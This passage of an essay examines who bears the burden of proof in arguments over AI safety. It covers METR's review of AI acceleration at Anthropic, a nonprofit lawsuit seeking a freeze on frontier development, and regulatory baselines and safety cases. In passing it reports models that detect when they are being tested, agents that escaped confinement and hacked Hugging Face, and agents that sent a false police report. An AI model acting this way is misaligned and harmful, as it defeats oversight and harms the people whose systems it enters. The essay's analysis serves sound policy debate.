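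Bodlović divides the claims that this test protects into cognitive and practical presumptions, and the difference affects what an opponent has to do. In his example, Diane has the cognitive presumption that the Earth is round, and Steve, a member of the Flat Earth Society, has the burden of proof. Steve must show that the Earth is flat to win, but to remove Diane's presumption he would only need to discredit the evidence for a round Earth until the two views looked equally plausible. Diane would then have to argue for her view too.

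A critic of AI can do something similar. Suppose people presume a model is safe because it did well in its tests. If she shows that the model detects when someone is testing it, the developer can no longer rely on that presumption and has to find other evidence, even though she hasn't proved that the model is dangerous.

The practical example concerns a party. Mark and Alice would like to go unless John will be there. They both detest John, who injured their daughter while driving drunk. The chance that he will come is about a half, and the party is about to start. Mark proposes that they act as if John will be there and stay at home. Four conditions make this a practical presumption:

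- they have to decide soon;
- the decision depends on whether John will be there;
- they don't know whether he will;
- they agree that missing a good party is a lesser evil than meeting him.

Alice can't defeat this presumption by pointing out that nobody knows where John is, because that uncertainty is the reason for having it. She needs evidence that he will stay away. Likewise, a developer who says there is no proof of danger may have answered a cognitive presumption against his model, but he hasn't answered a practical one.

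The first three conditions often hold when a regulator has to decide about a model. The fourth, that the parties agree which mistake would be worse, holds less reliably. Most people might agree that delaying a model for a few weeks is less bad than releasing one that helps someone make a biological weapon. If so, the regulator can presume the model is dangerous until the developer gives reasons to think otherwise. But Bostrom and a campaigner for a permanent ban on superintelligence disagree about which mistake would be worse, because Bostrom counts the people who will die without the medical advances superintelligence might bring.

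According to Bodlović, the two kinds of presumption require different kinds of reasons from people who reject them. Someone who rejects a cognitive presumption may begin by *explaining* their view, even if the explanation persuades nobody. Steve, for instance, could say why he distrusts scientists. Someone who rejects a practical presumption has to *argue* from reasons the other person can be expected to accept. So a critic who doubts that new technologies generally turn out well could start by explaining why she thinks AI is unusual, while a developer who wants a regulator to stop treating his model as dangerous needs evidence that the regulator will trust.

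### Whoever makes the positive claim

A legal maxim places the burden of proof on the person who affirms, not the person who denies. The rationale is that proving a negative is difficult or, some say, impossible. Bodlović notes that several philosophers disagree. In ordinary cases people prove negatives easily, for example by opening the fridge to show that there is no milk.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir point out in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* that scientists routinely draw conclusions from what they fail to find. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" can be a good argument if people have looked hard enough. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch a dangerous model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 4%. If they would catch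 it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 26%. Cotra worries about the second situation, because it is hard to tell whether companies have simply trained their models to do well on alignment tests.

The larger problem is that "AI is dangerous" and "AI is safe" are both positive claims, and either can be reworded as a negative one. "Safe" roughly means that AI won't cause a disaster, and "dangerous" might mean that people can't control it. The table shows who has the burden of proof when two people's opinions stay the same but their conversation opens differently.

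| Test | Critic: "AI is dangerous." Developer: "No, it isn't." | Developer: "AI is safe." Critic: "No, it isn't." |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks first | Critic | Developer |
| Rejects what is widely accepted | Developer, if listeners take "dangerous" to mean "able to do serious harm" | Critic, if listeners take "safe" to mean "safe enough for everyday use" |
| Makes the positive claim | Critic | Developer |
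| Has better access to the evidence | Developer | Developer |
| Is less biased | Probably the critic | Probably the critic |

The same listeners could easily accept both loose statements in the second row, because a technology can be safe enough for everyday use and still be able to do serious harm. Precise wording would help, but the parties would have to agree on it, and each has a reason to prefer wording that favours them.

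### Whoever has better access to the evidence

Bodlović illustrates the test of access with two friends in a bar. David tells Luke that it is Luke's turn to buy the drinks, but Luke bought the last round and has the receipt in his pocket. Although David started the argument and is wrong, the test places the burden of proof on Luke, because the argument will end fastest if he shows the receipt. It doesn't matter how either of them phrases his claim, since the phrasing doesn't change who has the receipt.

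AI companies hold a lot of this kind of evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey. The report only summarised the results. An outside critic could not have obtained any of this evidence herself.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, shows how much can depend on who sees the details. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though it had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less confident. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought a factor above two was plausible, although it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from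 the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a criticism nobody could have made properly from the public version.

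METR wrote the review as part of a larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as calling this access "unprecedented". The investigation produced the estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

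The public got much less information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one, but readers can't check whether it is.

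Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in September that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would then still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. She gave three reasons. AI companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is hard for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards. And everyone could see which evaluators were competent, so a company would gain less by hiring a friendly one. She acknowledged that complete openness is impossible. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code.

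Her argument is also a reason to change the test of access. Luke's receipt already exists, but much of the evidence about whether people could lose control of AI doesn't, and Cotra thinks the main task is to produce it. If the burden fell only on people who already had evidence, a company could avoid it by not testing its models. It makes more sense to put the burden on whoever could most easily get the evidence, which is usually still the developer, because it has the models.

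### The case for keeping evidence secret

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reply deserves to be taken seriously, especially by people who fear rapid progress. If the redacted pages show which uses of AI speed up research the most, publishing them would help every other laboratory go faster. Cotra's first reason for openness is that competitors learn from what companies publish, which is also why Anthropic is reluctant. She wants them to learn how to make models safe, while Anthropic fears they would learn how to improve models faster. An evaluator could try to publish the safety details and withhold those that would speed up development, but this is harder for a study of acceleration, which is about the dangerous information itself, than for a description of how a company monitors its models.

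The reply is a reason not to publish the evidence, but not a reason to withhold it from everyone. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the material was highly commercially sensitive and useful to other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) answered the same day in a letter with the same title. He recognised the case against publication, asked for a confidential copy instead, and gave the company until 11 December. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should also see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

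Confidential disclosure would address most of Anthropic's objection if the committee could keep the information secret. It would address less of Cotra's concern, because the public would have to trust the committee's judgement as well as METR's, and few MPs could assess data on model training without expert help.

A refusal to produce evidence is weaker grounds for suspicion when there is a good reason for secrecy. Suppose David, in the bar, is 30% sure that Luke didn't pay. If Luke did pay, there is perhaps a 5% chance that he would refuse to produce the receipt, and if he didn't pay, he has no receipt to produce. His refusal should raise David's suspicion from 30% to about 90%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a company's secret evidence is alarming. The company might withhold alarming evidence 90% of the time, but it might also withhold reassuring evidence 60% of the time to protect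 its methods. Its refusal then raises the chance that the evidence is alarming only to about 39%. These numbers are invented for illustration. The company's silence still doesn't reassure anyone, so it can't count towards meeting a burden of proof.

### When everyone has seen the evidence

Even complete access to the evidence may not settle the matter. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about what it meant. It estimated that progress was twice as fast, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If a law required a company to stop training new models once AI had more than doubled its rate of progress, neither Anthropic nor a critic could show from METR's estimate whether Anthropic had passed the limit, even if both had read all the evidence.

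Under the test of access, the developer must produce the evidence he has, but the test doesn't determine who should lose if that evidence is inconclusive. Luke's receipt makes the test look more powerful than it is, because a receipt settles the question. If it were too smudged to read, the friends would need another way to decide who pays, and it would be unreasonable to make Luke buy a second round just because he had been carrying the receipt.

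Access to evidence also varies with the question. A developer knows most about his own models, but if he opposes a slowdown because China would overtake the United States, intelligence agencies probably have the best evidence. Nobody has direct evidence yet on whether people could control a superintelligence. Developers can run relevant experiments on weaker models, so they still have work to do under this test, but those experiments could leave the question open for a long time.

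### Whoever is less biased

David now wants to buy Luke's car. Luke has owned it for years and knows its faults, so under the test of access, he would have to prove that it runs well. But Luke wants to sell it, so he may not tell the truth. Bodlović suggests that if the aim is to find out the car's condition, David should have the burden, because he really wants to know. This is the idea behind the old rule of *caveat emptor*, or "let the buyer beware".

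Unlike the test of access, the test of bias may put the burden on the critic of an AI company, because the company earns money from its models and has a motive to believe that they are safe. Cotra similarly says that outside scientists would suffer from a loss of control but have less to gain than company employees from going faster. However, David can drive the car or pay a mechanic to inspect it. The critic can't inspect an unreleased model unless the developer lets her, so making her meet the burden alone would be unfair and would fail to uncover the truth.

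The natural solution is an independent evaluator with access to the company's data, like a mechanic who inspects a car for a buyer. Such an evaluator has much of the developer's knowledge and less motive to deceive. METR's investigation of Anthropic was an attempt at this. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as what the team wanted to find. But an evaluator is less useful if it isn't allowed to disclose what it saw.

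Another weakness of the test, as a rule for open argument, is that people disagree about who is biased. The developer can reply that campaigners' reputations and donations depend on alarm. If the two then argue about each other's motives, they may never discuss the model itself. It is also somewhat perverse to give the lighter burden to the person everybody trusts less, and doing so makes sense only if someone else will do the work of proof properly.

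### Should burdens be uneven at all?

All five tests assume that one side should have more to prove than the other. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) argues that this is legitimate much less often than people suppose. Dare and Kingsbury accept unequal burdens in formal debates and in law, where they think truth is not the primary aim. When people only want to find out what is true, everyone should believe a claim as strongly as the evidence supports it, and giving either side an advantage would interfere with that. On this view, researchers who ask how much AI speeds up research should favour neither the developer nor the critic. A regulator deciding whether to license a model can treat them unequally, because a wrong decision in one direction may do more harm.

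Aijaz and colleagues reply that Dare and Kingsbury are right about the evidence a person needs to *have* but wrong about the evidence a person needs to *provide*. We ask for proof from someone who denies that dinosaurs are extinct but not from someone who says they are, because everyone already knows the grounds for saying so and reciting them would waste time. An uneven duty to provide evidence can therefore help people who care only about the truth. In the example of Luke's receipt, both friends find out sooner who paid if he is the one who has to provide evidence.

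This defence is strongest for the test of access, because making the person with the evidence produce it saves everyone time. It is much weaker for the test of who speaks first, because speaking before the developer doesn't make a critic's evidence any easier to obtain.

Aijaz and colleagues also allow that when someone is about to act on a claim, one side may need better evidence than the other. If releasing an unsafe model would be disastrous, whoever releases it needs better evidence that it is safe than someone who holds it back needs that it is dangerous. The standard of evidence can also rise over time. In their example, a manufacturer thinks his product is reliable because it meets the industry's standard, until a rival's product meets a stricter one. He may then have to judge his own product by the stricter standard. An AI developer could face the same problem if a competitor invented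 a better test for deception, but if the competitor kept the test confidential, the developer might never find out that its own evidence was no longer good enough.

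## How courts and regulators fix a baseline

Courts can't let the parties argue about the status quo indefinitely, because a judge has to grant or refuse the plaintiff's request even when the evidence is inconclusive. US courts have a rule for what counts as the status quo when someone asks them to stop an activity before trial, and federal agencies have had a rule for what counts as doing nothing. For medicines and some other products, Congress avoided the question by requiring manufacturers to show that a product is safe before they sell it.

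### The last uncontested state of affairs

A *preliminary injunction* is a court order that restrains someone until a trial can decide who is right. Courts usually say its purpose is to preserve the status quo, which many define as the last uncontested state of affairs before the dispute. That state may have ended well before the plaintiff sued. In *GoTo.com v. Walt Disney Company* (2000), a search engine accused Disney of copying its logo. A federal appeals court held that the status quo was the situation before Disney started using the logo, because otherwise plaintiffs would be helpless once the copying had begun.

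This rule prevents people from gaining an advantage by acting before anyone can object. Whately's presumption has no such safeguard, since a company that built its products quickly enough would soon count as an existing institution.

Identifying the status quo doesn't win the case, however. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), whose test the Supreme Court reaffirmed in 2024, a plaintiff in federal court must show four things:

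- they will probably win at trial;
- they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships favours them;
- the order is in the public interest.

A possibility of irreparable harm isn't enough to get an injunction. A campaigner who put the chance of extinction at 10% might therefore persuade a legislature to act but fail to persuade a court. California's courts are more flexible. They consider both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before the case is decided, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

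Some judges distrust the idea of preserving the status quo. In *Canal Authority v. Callaway* (1974), another federal appeals court saw no "particular magic" in the phrase and said that if the existing situation is causing irreparable harm, a court may have to change it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out in *Labrador v. Poe* (2024) that when someone challenges a new law, the status quo could be the situation before the law passed, after it passed, or after a lower court ruled on it, and he saw no good general way to choose among them.

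### The suit against frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an order stopping each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best it had on that date. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Such an order would let the companies keep selling their current products.

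Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control.

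The nonprofits have the burden of proof because they are the plaintiffs. They also had to show that they were entitled to sue, which under this law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, so fear of a future catastrophe isn't enough. EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable says it diverted resources from its other work to deal with AI risks. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna.

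A public authority would have found it easier to get an injunction. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the same court held that if a government body seeks to stop a breach of a law that expressly provides for injunctions, and shows that it will probably win, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. The nonprofits don't get the presumption, even if their evidence is as good as a county's.

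Much of that evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a statement in Anthropic's November share-offering documents that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They also describe agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Whately thought that a person's own words could bind them to a conclusion but couldn't prove it true. Courts go further and treat a party's statements as evidence against it. Amodei's estimate is therefore evidence against Anthropic, but the nonprofits will need other evidence to show that Meta's models are dangerous.

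### Which date would count

The rule about the last uncontested state of affairs applies to orders that last until trial. If the nonprofits asked for such an order, the judge could choose among at least three dates for the baseline.

| Possible status quo | Reason for choosing it | Effect of restoring or preserving it |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2023 | Campaigners then published an open letter asking for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Nearly all current models would come off the market |
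| Before July 2026 | OpenAI's agents had not yet escaped and hacked Hugging Face | Companies would withdraw the models they have developed since |
| 12 November 2026 | The nonprofits sued, and chose this date as their limit | Companies would keep what they had but build nothing more capable |

Under the Disney ruling, the status quo is the state of affairs before the disputed conduct rather than before the lawsuit, which supports using one of the earlier dates. The nonprofits could therefore argue that they are asking for less than a full return to the status quo. The companies could reply that the open letter came from other people, and that in the last uncontested state of affairs between the companies and the nonprofits, the companies were training a better model every few months. Continued development would then be the baseline. A judge would probably pay more attention to the quarrel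 between the parties than to the wider public debate, but would still have to decide when that quarrel began and whether the disputed conduct was building a particular model or repeatedly building better ones.

Whichever date the judge chose, the requested order would preserve the level of AI capability and stop the activity that raises it. California law partly addresses this by distinguishing two kinds of injunction. A *prohibitory* injunction forbids conduct and normally stays in force while the defendant appeals. A *mandatory* injunction requires the defendant to do something that changes the parties' positions, and an appeal automatically suspends it. In *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021), California's Supreme Court explained that an order to stop repeated violations of the law doesn't become mandatory just because the defendant has to give up something it was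 already doing. In such cases, it is clearer to measure the status quo from before the disputed conduct began.

By this reasoning, an order to stop training more capable models looks prohibitory, so the companies couldn't resume training just by appealing. They might respond that it would force them to dismantle research programmes worth billions of dollars, which sounds more like a mandatory order. The choice of baseline could determine whether frontier development continues during an appeal that might take a year or more.

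The cut-off also treats the companies differently. Each would have to stay below its own best system, so Meta couldn't build a model as capable as one that Anthropic already has. It is also unclear what "more capable" means for a model that is better than its predecessor at mathematics but worse at hacking. The order also covers autonomous research, and the companies may already use AI in this way. If they do, stopping it would depart from how they worked on 12 November, though it would restore how they worked a few years earlier.

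Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that after Florida filed a motion against OpenAI in September, the company said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. If the pause was still in force in November, a freeze would have preserved OpenAI's current conduct while changing everyone else's. Florida makes a similar point in its motion, which asks for a temporary injunction against developing new models without independent safeguards. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state argued OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". However, a company can consistently support a slowdown for the whole industry and object to being the only one restrained.

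All the defendants except Meta also face the opposite complaint. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses them of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The disputed conduct there is the slowdown, so the last uncontested state of affairs is the race that came before it. Two judges could both apply the rule correctly, with one treating rapid development as the status quo and the other treating it as the departure, because they would be deciding different disputes.

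Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the nonprofits have good evidence of real safety problems but a much weaker case for this particular injunction. He objects that they tend to assume a system can't be controlled if it isn't fully understood, although nobody can predict with complete certainty how aircraft or medicines will behave either. The objection is partly fair. The escaped agents are better evidence of a failure of control than anything in the complaint about "black boxes", but they don't show that every more capable model would escape.

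The injunction rule is much less useful outside court. A judge can name the parties, fix a date, hear evidence and punish anyone who disobeys, and the losing side can appeal. People who argue about AI in newspapers have no such procedure, and they would disagree about when AI development was last uncontested. The reasoning behind the Disney ruling still applies. If it is unfair to gain a presumption merely by acting before others could object, an AI company can't rely on the fact that its models already exist. But Disney had to stop because it was probably infringing a trademark, while the public argument is about whether AI companies are doing anything wrong.

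### Two meanings of "no action"

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency that plans to build or approve a major project must study its environmental effects and compare it with alternatives, including no action. In 1981 guidance known as the *Forty Most Asked Questions*, the White House Council on Environmental Quality explained that "no action" can mean two things. When an agency is revising its plan for something already under way, such as logging in a national forest, no action means continuing under the existing plan. For a new project, such as a dam, it means not building it.

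The forest example corresponds to a baseline of continued AI development, and the dam example to a baseline without advanced AI. A government reviewing its rules for existing chatbots would, like the forest managers, compare new rules with the present ones. If it were deciding whether to let a company build a superintelligence, it would compare having superintelligence with not having it. The guidance thus gives a reason to use different baselines for different decisions, which Whately's theory does not. It works less well for the next model in a series, because a developer will describe the model as a continuation of existing work, like further logging, while a critic will describe it as a new project, like the dam.

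The choice of baseline can make the same policy look very different. Suppose AI systems cause 100 serious incidents a year under present rules and would cause 60 under stricter ones. The stricter rules would prevent 40 incidents a year compared with present rules, but an industry following them would still cause 60 more than would occur in a world without such systems.

When the licence for an old hydroelectric project on Oregon's McKenzie River came up for renewal, conservationists wanted the federal regulator to measure the project's effects against the river as it would be without it. The regulator instead used the river as it was, with the project in place, and a federal appeals court allowed this in *American Rivers v. FERC* (2000). An AI company could cite the decision to argue that models already in service belong in the baseline. Its critics could answer that a new, larger model is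 like a second, larger dam, which even an established power company has to treat as a new project.

Under the 1981 guidance, agencies should also include what other people would predictably do if the agency took no action. If an agency refuses to allow a railway to a factory, for example, the owner may build a road and bring in lorries, so the agency should count the traffic. Applied to AI, this means that neither supporters of an American halt nor opponents of any new law can describe their preferred course as leaving things alone. Someone who favours a halt should say what Chinese companies would do in response. Someone who opposes any new law should say what American companies would do without one, since they won't stop at the models they have now.

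This guidance now has less legal weight because the Council rescinded its regulations under the Act in 2025. The Act still requires agencies to consider alternatives, and since 2023 it has required their analysis of the no-action alternative to include any negative environmental effects of *not* carrying out the project. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a review should cover. An agency therefore has a good deal of freedom to choose its baseline, provided it explains the choice.

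The Act doesn't dictate the outcome, either. An agency can approve a dam even after finding that it would damage a river more than no action would. This makes the "no action" rule easier to use in public argument than the injunction rule, because anyone can ask a campaigner or a developer, without a judge's authority, to describe what would happen under their own version of doing nothing. The answer makes the comparison fairer but doesn't shift the burden of proof.

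### Making the manufacturer show safety

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Food and Drug Administration must refuse to approve a new drug if the manufacturer's studies don't show that it is safe. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. The same Act has the opposite rule for dietary supplements. Since 1994, the government has had the burden of proving that a supplement is unsafe, so a company can usually keep selling one while officials gather evidence against it.

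A patient may take a drug and a dietary supplement together, but the burden of proof differs because Congress put them in different categories. Congress could do the same for AI models. People who say that AI should follow "the rule for other products" have to say which products, and why a model is more like a drug than a supplement. The best reason to treat a model like a drug is the harm it could do before anyone found the problem.

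Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a version of the drug rule in *Affirmative safety* (2024). A developer of high-risk AI would have to make a positive case that its activities kept certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Failing to find danger would not be enough. The approach comes from nuclear safety and other dangerous fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses a guideline of less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core will suffer serious damage. The evidence for an AI model would cover its behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

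A risk threshold differs from Yampolskiy's demand for proof of perfect safety because it allows some risk. It also sensibly leaves the regulator or legislature to decide how much risk is acceptable, and requires the developer to show that the model is within that limit.

A developer would do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), point out that aviation and nuclear power already use them. Britain also requires them for offshore oil and gas installations, a reform that followed the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not enable a serious cyberattack", and divides it into smaller claims that tests or other evidence can support. A critic can then challenge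 a particular step instead of the general idea that the model is safe.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

- the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe;
- it might be capable, but outside controls would stop it;
- it could get around the controls, but it is trustworthy and wouldn't try;
- AI advisers that are themselves credible judge it to be safe.

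The argument from incapacity is the easiest to check, but it stops being available as models improve. After July, OpenAI could hardly argue that its agents were unable to break into another company's systems. The argument from control also became weaker, because those agents were supposed to be confined. The remaining arguments rest on trustworthiness, which is hard to establish if a model can tell when it is being tested, and on the opinion of AI advisers, which would first have to be shown to be trustworthy themselves.

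Testing alone won't meet a strict threshold. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the highest failure rate *p* that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, a developer could claim a failure rate below about 0.03%. If people used the model a million times a day, that would still allow up to 300 failures daily. To claim a rate below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean tests, all of which would have to resemble real use.

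This is one reason to think no one can yet meet the burden for advanced AI. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that if very powerful systems arrived within a few years, companies were unlikely to produce safety cases that gave high assurance. Supporters of affirmative safety can reply that nobody has a right to sell a drug just because its risks are too hard to test. That is a sound reply to a developer who finds the rule unfair, but it doesn't address Westover's worry that auditors under pressure would approve dangerous models anyway, which would make people feel safer than they are.

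In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recently completed safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious dangers because they assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". They were formally required to show that it was safe, but in practice they treated its more than 30 years of flying as evidence that it was. AI auditors could make the same mistake with a model whose predecessors had caused no serious trouble.

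### Who must show what under present rules

No general US law requires a developer to show that an AI model is safe before releasing it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Under a purely voluntary scheme, officials who find something alarming can ask the company to wait, but the company can refuse without having to show that the model is safe.

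The government had a stronger power in export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals, so the company has to persuade the department to let it go ahead. The Act also exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual rules for judicial review, which leaves a company with fewer ways to make officials justify their decisions than Disney had when it faced an injunction.

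Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. That seems right in that developers have to satisfy the government. But the FDA's rules specify what kind of studies a drug company needs, whereas the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework. A developer may thus have the burden of proof without knowing the standard. Such a decision is legally binding, but that gives other people no reason to believe that the model was dangerous. Neither the withdrawal of Anthropic's models nor their return proves whether they were safe.

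The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September, asks companies to commission outside safety checks and to track risks during training and deployment. A company that signs it accepts a duty to produce evidence, and critics can fairly hold it to that. But EconoTimes notes that the accord has no mandatory timeline or sanction, so it penalizes no one if the evidence is poor. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, while being open to more safeguards. The nonprofits reject this arrangement in their suit and say that no other industry with such dangerous products has a right to regulate itself.

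AI companies' own promises have sometimes been stricter than the law. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to stop if it couldn't show that the required measures were in place. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world might be less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued.

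Anthropic still gives reasons by publishing reports on the risks of its models, but it has changed the default for when those reasons are inadequate. Under the old policy, a gap in the safety measures would have stopped development, while under the new one development can continue and the company explains the risk. Its argument about competitors concerns whether stopping would help, and could be correct without the models being any safer.

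Anthropic could make this change because it had imposed the rule on itself. The FDA can't excuse a drug company from safety studies on the grounds that a rival is about to sell an untested pill, and a company under an injunction has to ask the court to lift it. OpenAI's pause in September has the same weakness as Anthropic's old promise. OpenAI said it would resume training once its most capable models had additional safeguards, and unless a court grants Florida's motion, the company will decide for itself when those safeguards are good enough.

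## Status quo bias and deciding without a presumption

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it changed what would happen if the evidence of safety fell short. Calling an option the status quo can influence people even when the label doesn't change what would happen. Psychologists and economists call this *status quo bias*, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing one. If the bias is common, a presumption for existing arrangements may seem more reasonable than it is.

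### Experiments on the status quo

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a series of imaginary decisions. In one, a student had inherited cash and could invest it in a moderately risky company, a very risky one, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Other students read that much of the inheritance was already in one of these investments, and that the tax and fees for changing it were insignificant. Of the students who inherited cash, 32% chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% of those who had inherited the bonds and 21% of those who had inherited a different investment.

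These groups were small, and the one that inherited the bonds had only 19 students. But in 46 of the 66 comparisons across all the questions, an option was likewise most popular as the status quo and least popular when something else was. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in a formula. If a share *n* of people would choose an option under neutral wording, the share who choose it is about

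0.17 + 0.83*n* when it is the status quo, and 0.83*n* when another option is.

If half of people would otherwise choose an option, about 59% therefore choose it when it is the status quo. With four options that would otherwise be equally popular, about 38% choose the status quo and about 21% choose each of the others.

The status quo also affected the quantities students chose. Acting as water commissioners in a drought, they gave a town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if he had given it 300,000. The old allocation influenced them even though they had detailed figures on how much water the town and the farmers needed. Legislators setting a speed limit for AI development might likewise start from the current speed.

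In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four questions from the original study, which they thought was too small to give precise results. They publicly registered their plans first, then put the questions to two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias in questions about investments, college jobs and a road safety budget, but little sign of it in a question about the colour of a new car. The bias was strongest in the budget question, the only one of the four about public policy.

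The exception suggests that some of the preference is sensible. Changing the colour of a car that hasn't arrived costs almost nothing, and the buyer knows what they will get. Someone who changes jobs has to move house and may dislike the new college. Xiao and colleagues doubt that such reasons explain the whole preference, since the investment question ruled out the costs of changing. Neither study covered AI, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

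### The wording of the 2025 poll

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% of Americans support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". The 5% had said that companies should develop the technology "as quickly as possible", and the institute called this the status quo afterwards. The institute's phrase isn't among the answers described in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by Bryson Gillette, which surveyed 2,000 adults for the institute. If people had read the label before answering, it might have affected the result.

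Another answer was that development should go ahead "through normal business processes", which describes the present arrangement at least as well. Between them, the two answers were chosen by 16% of people for superhuman AI and 17% for AI at the level of a human expert. (The executive summary gives the second figure as just under one in ten, which doesn't match the detailed results.) If both answers count as support for the status quo, that support was about three times what the institute reported, though still low. For superhuman AI, 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and about another 34% would wait until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable.

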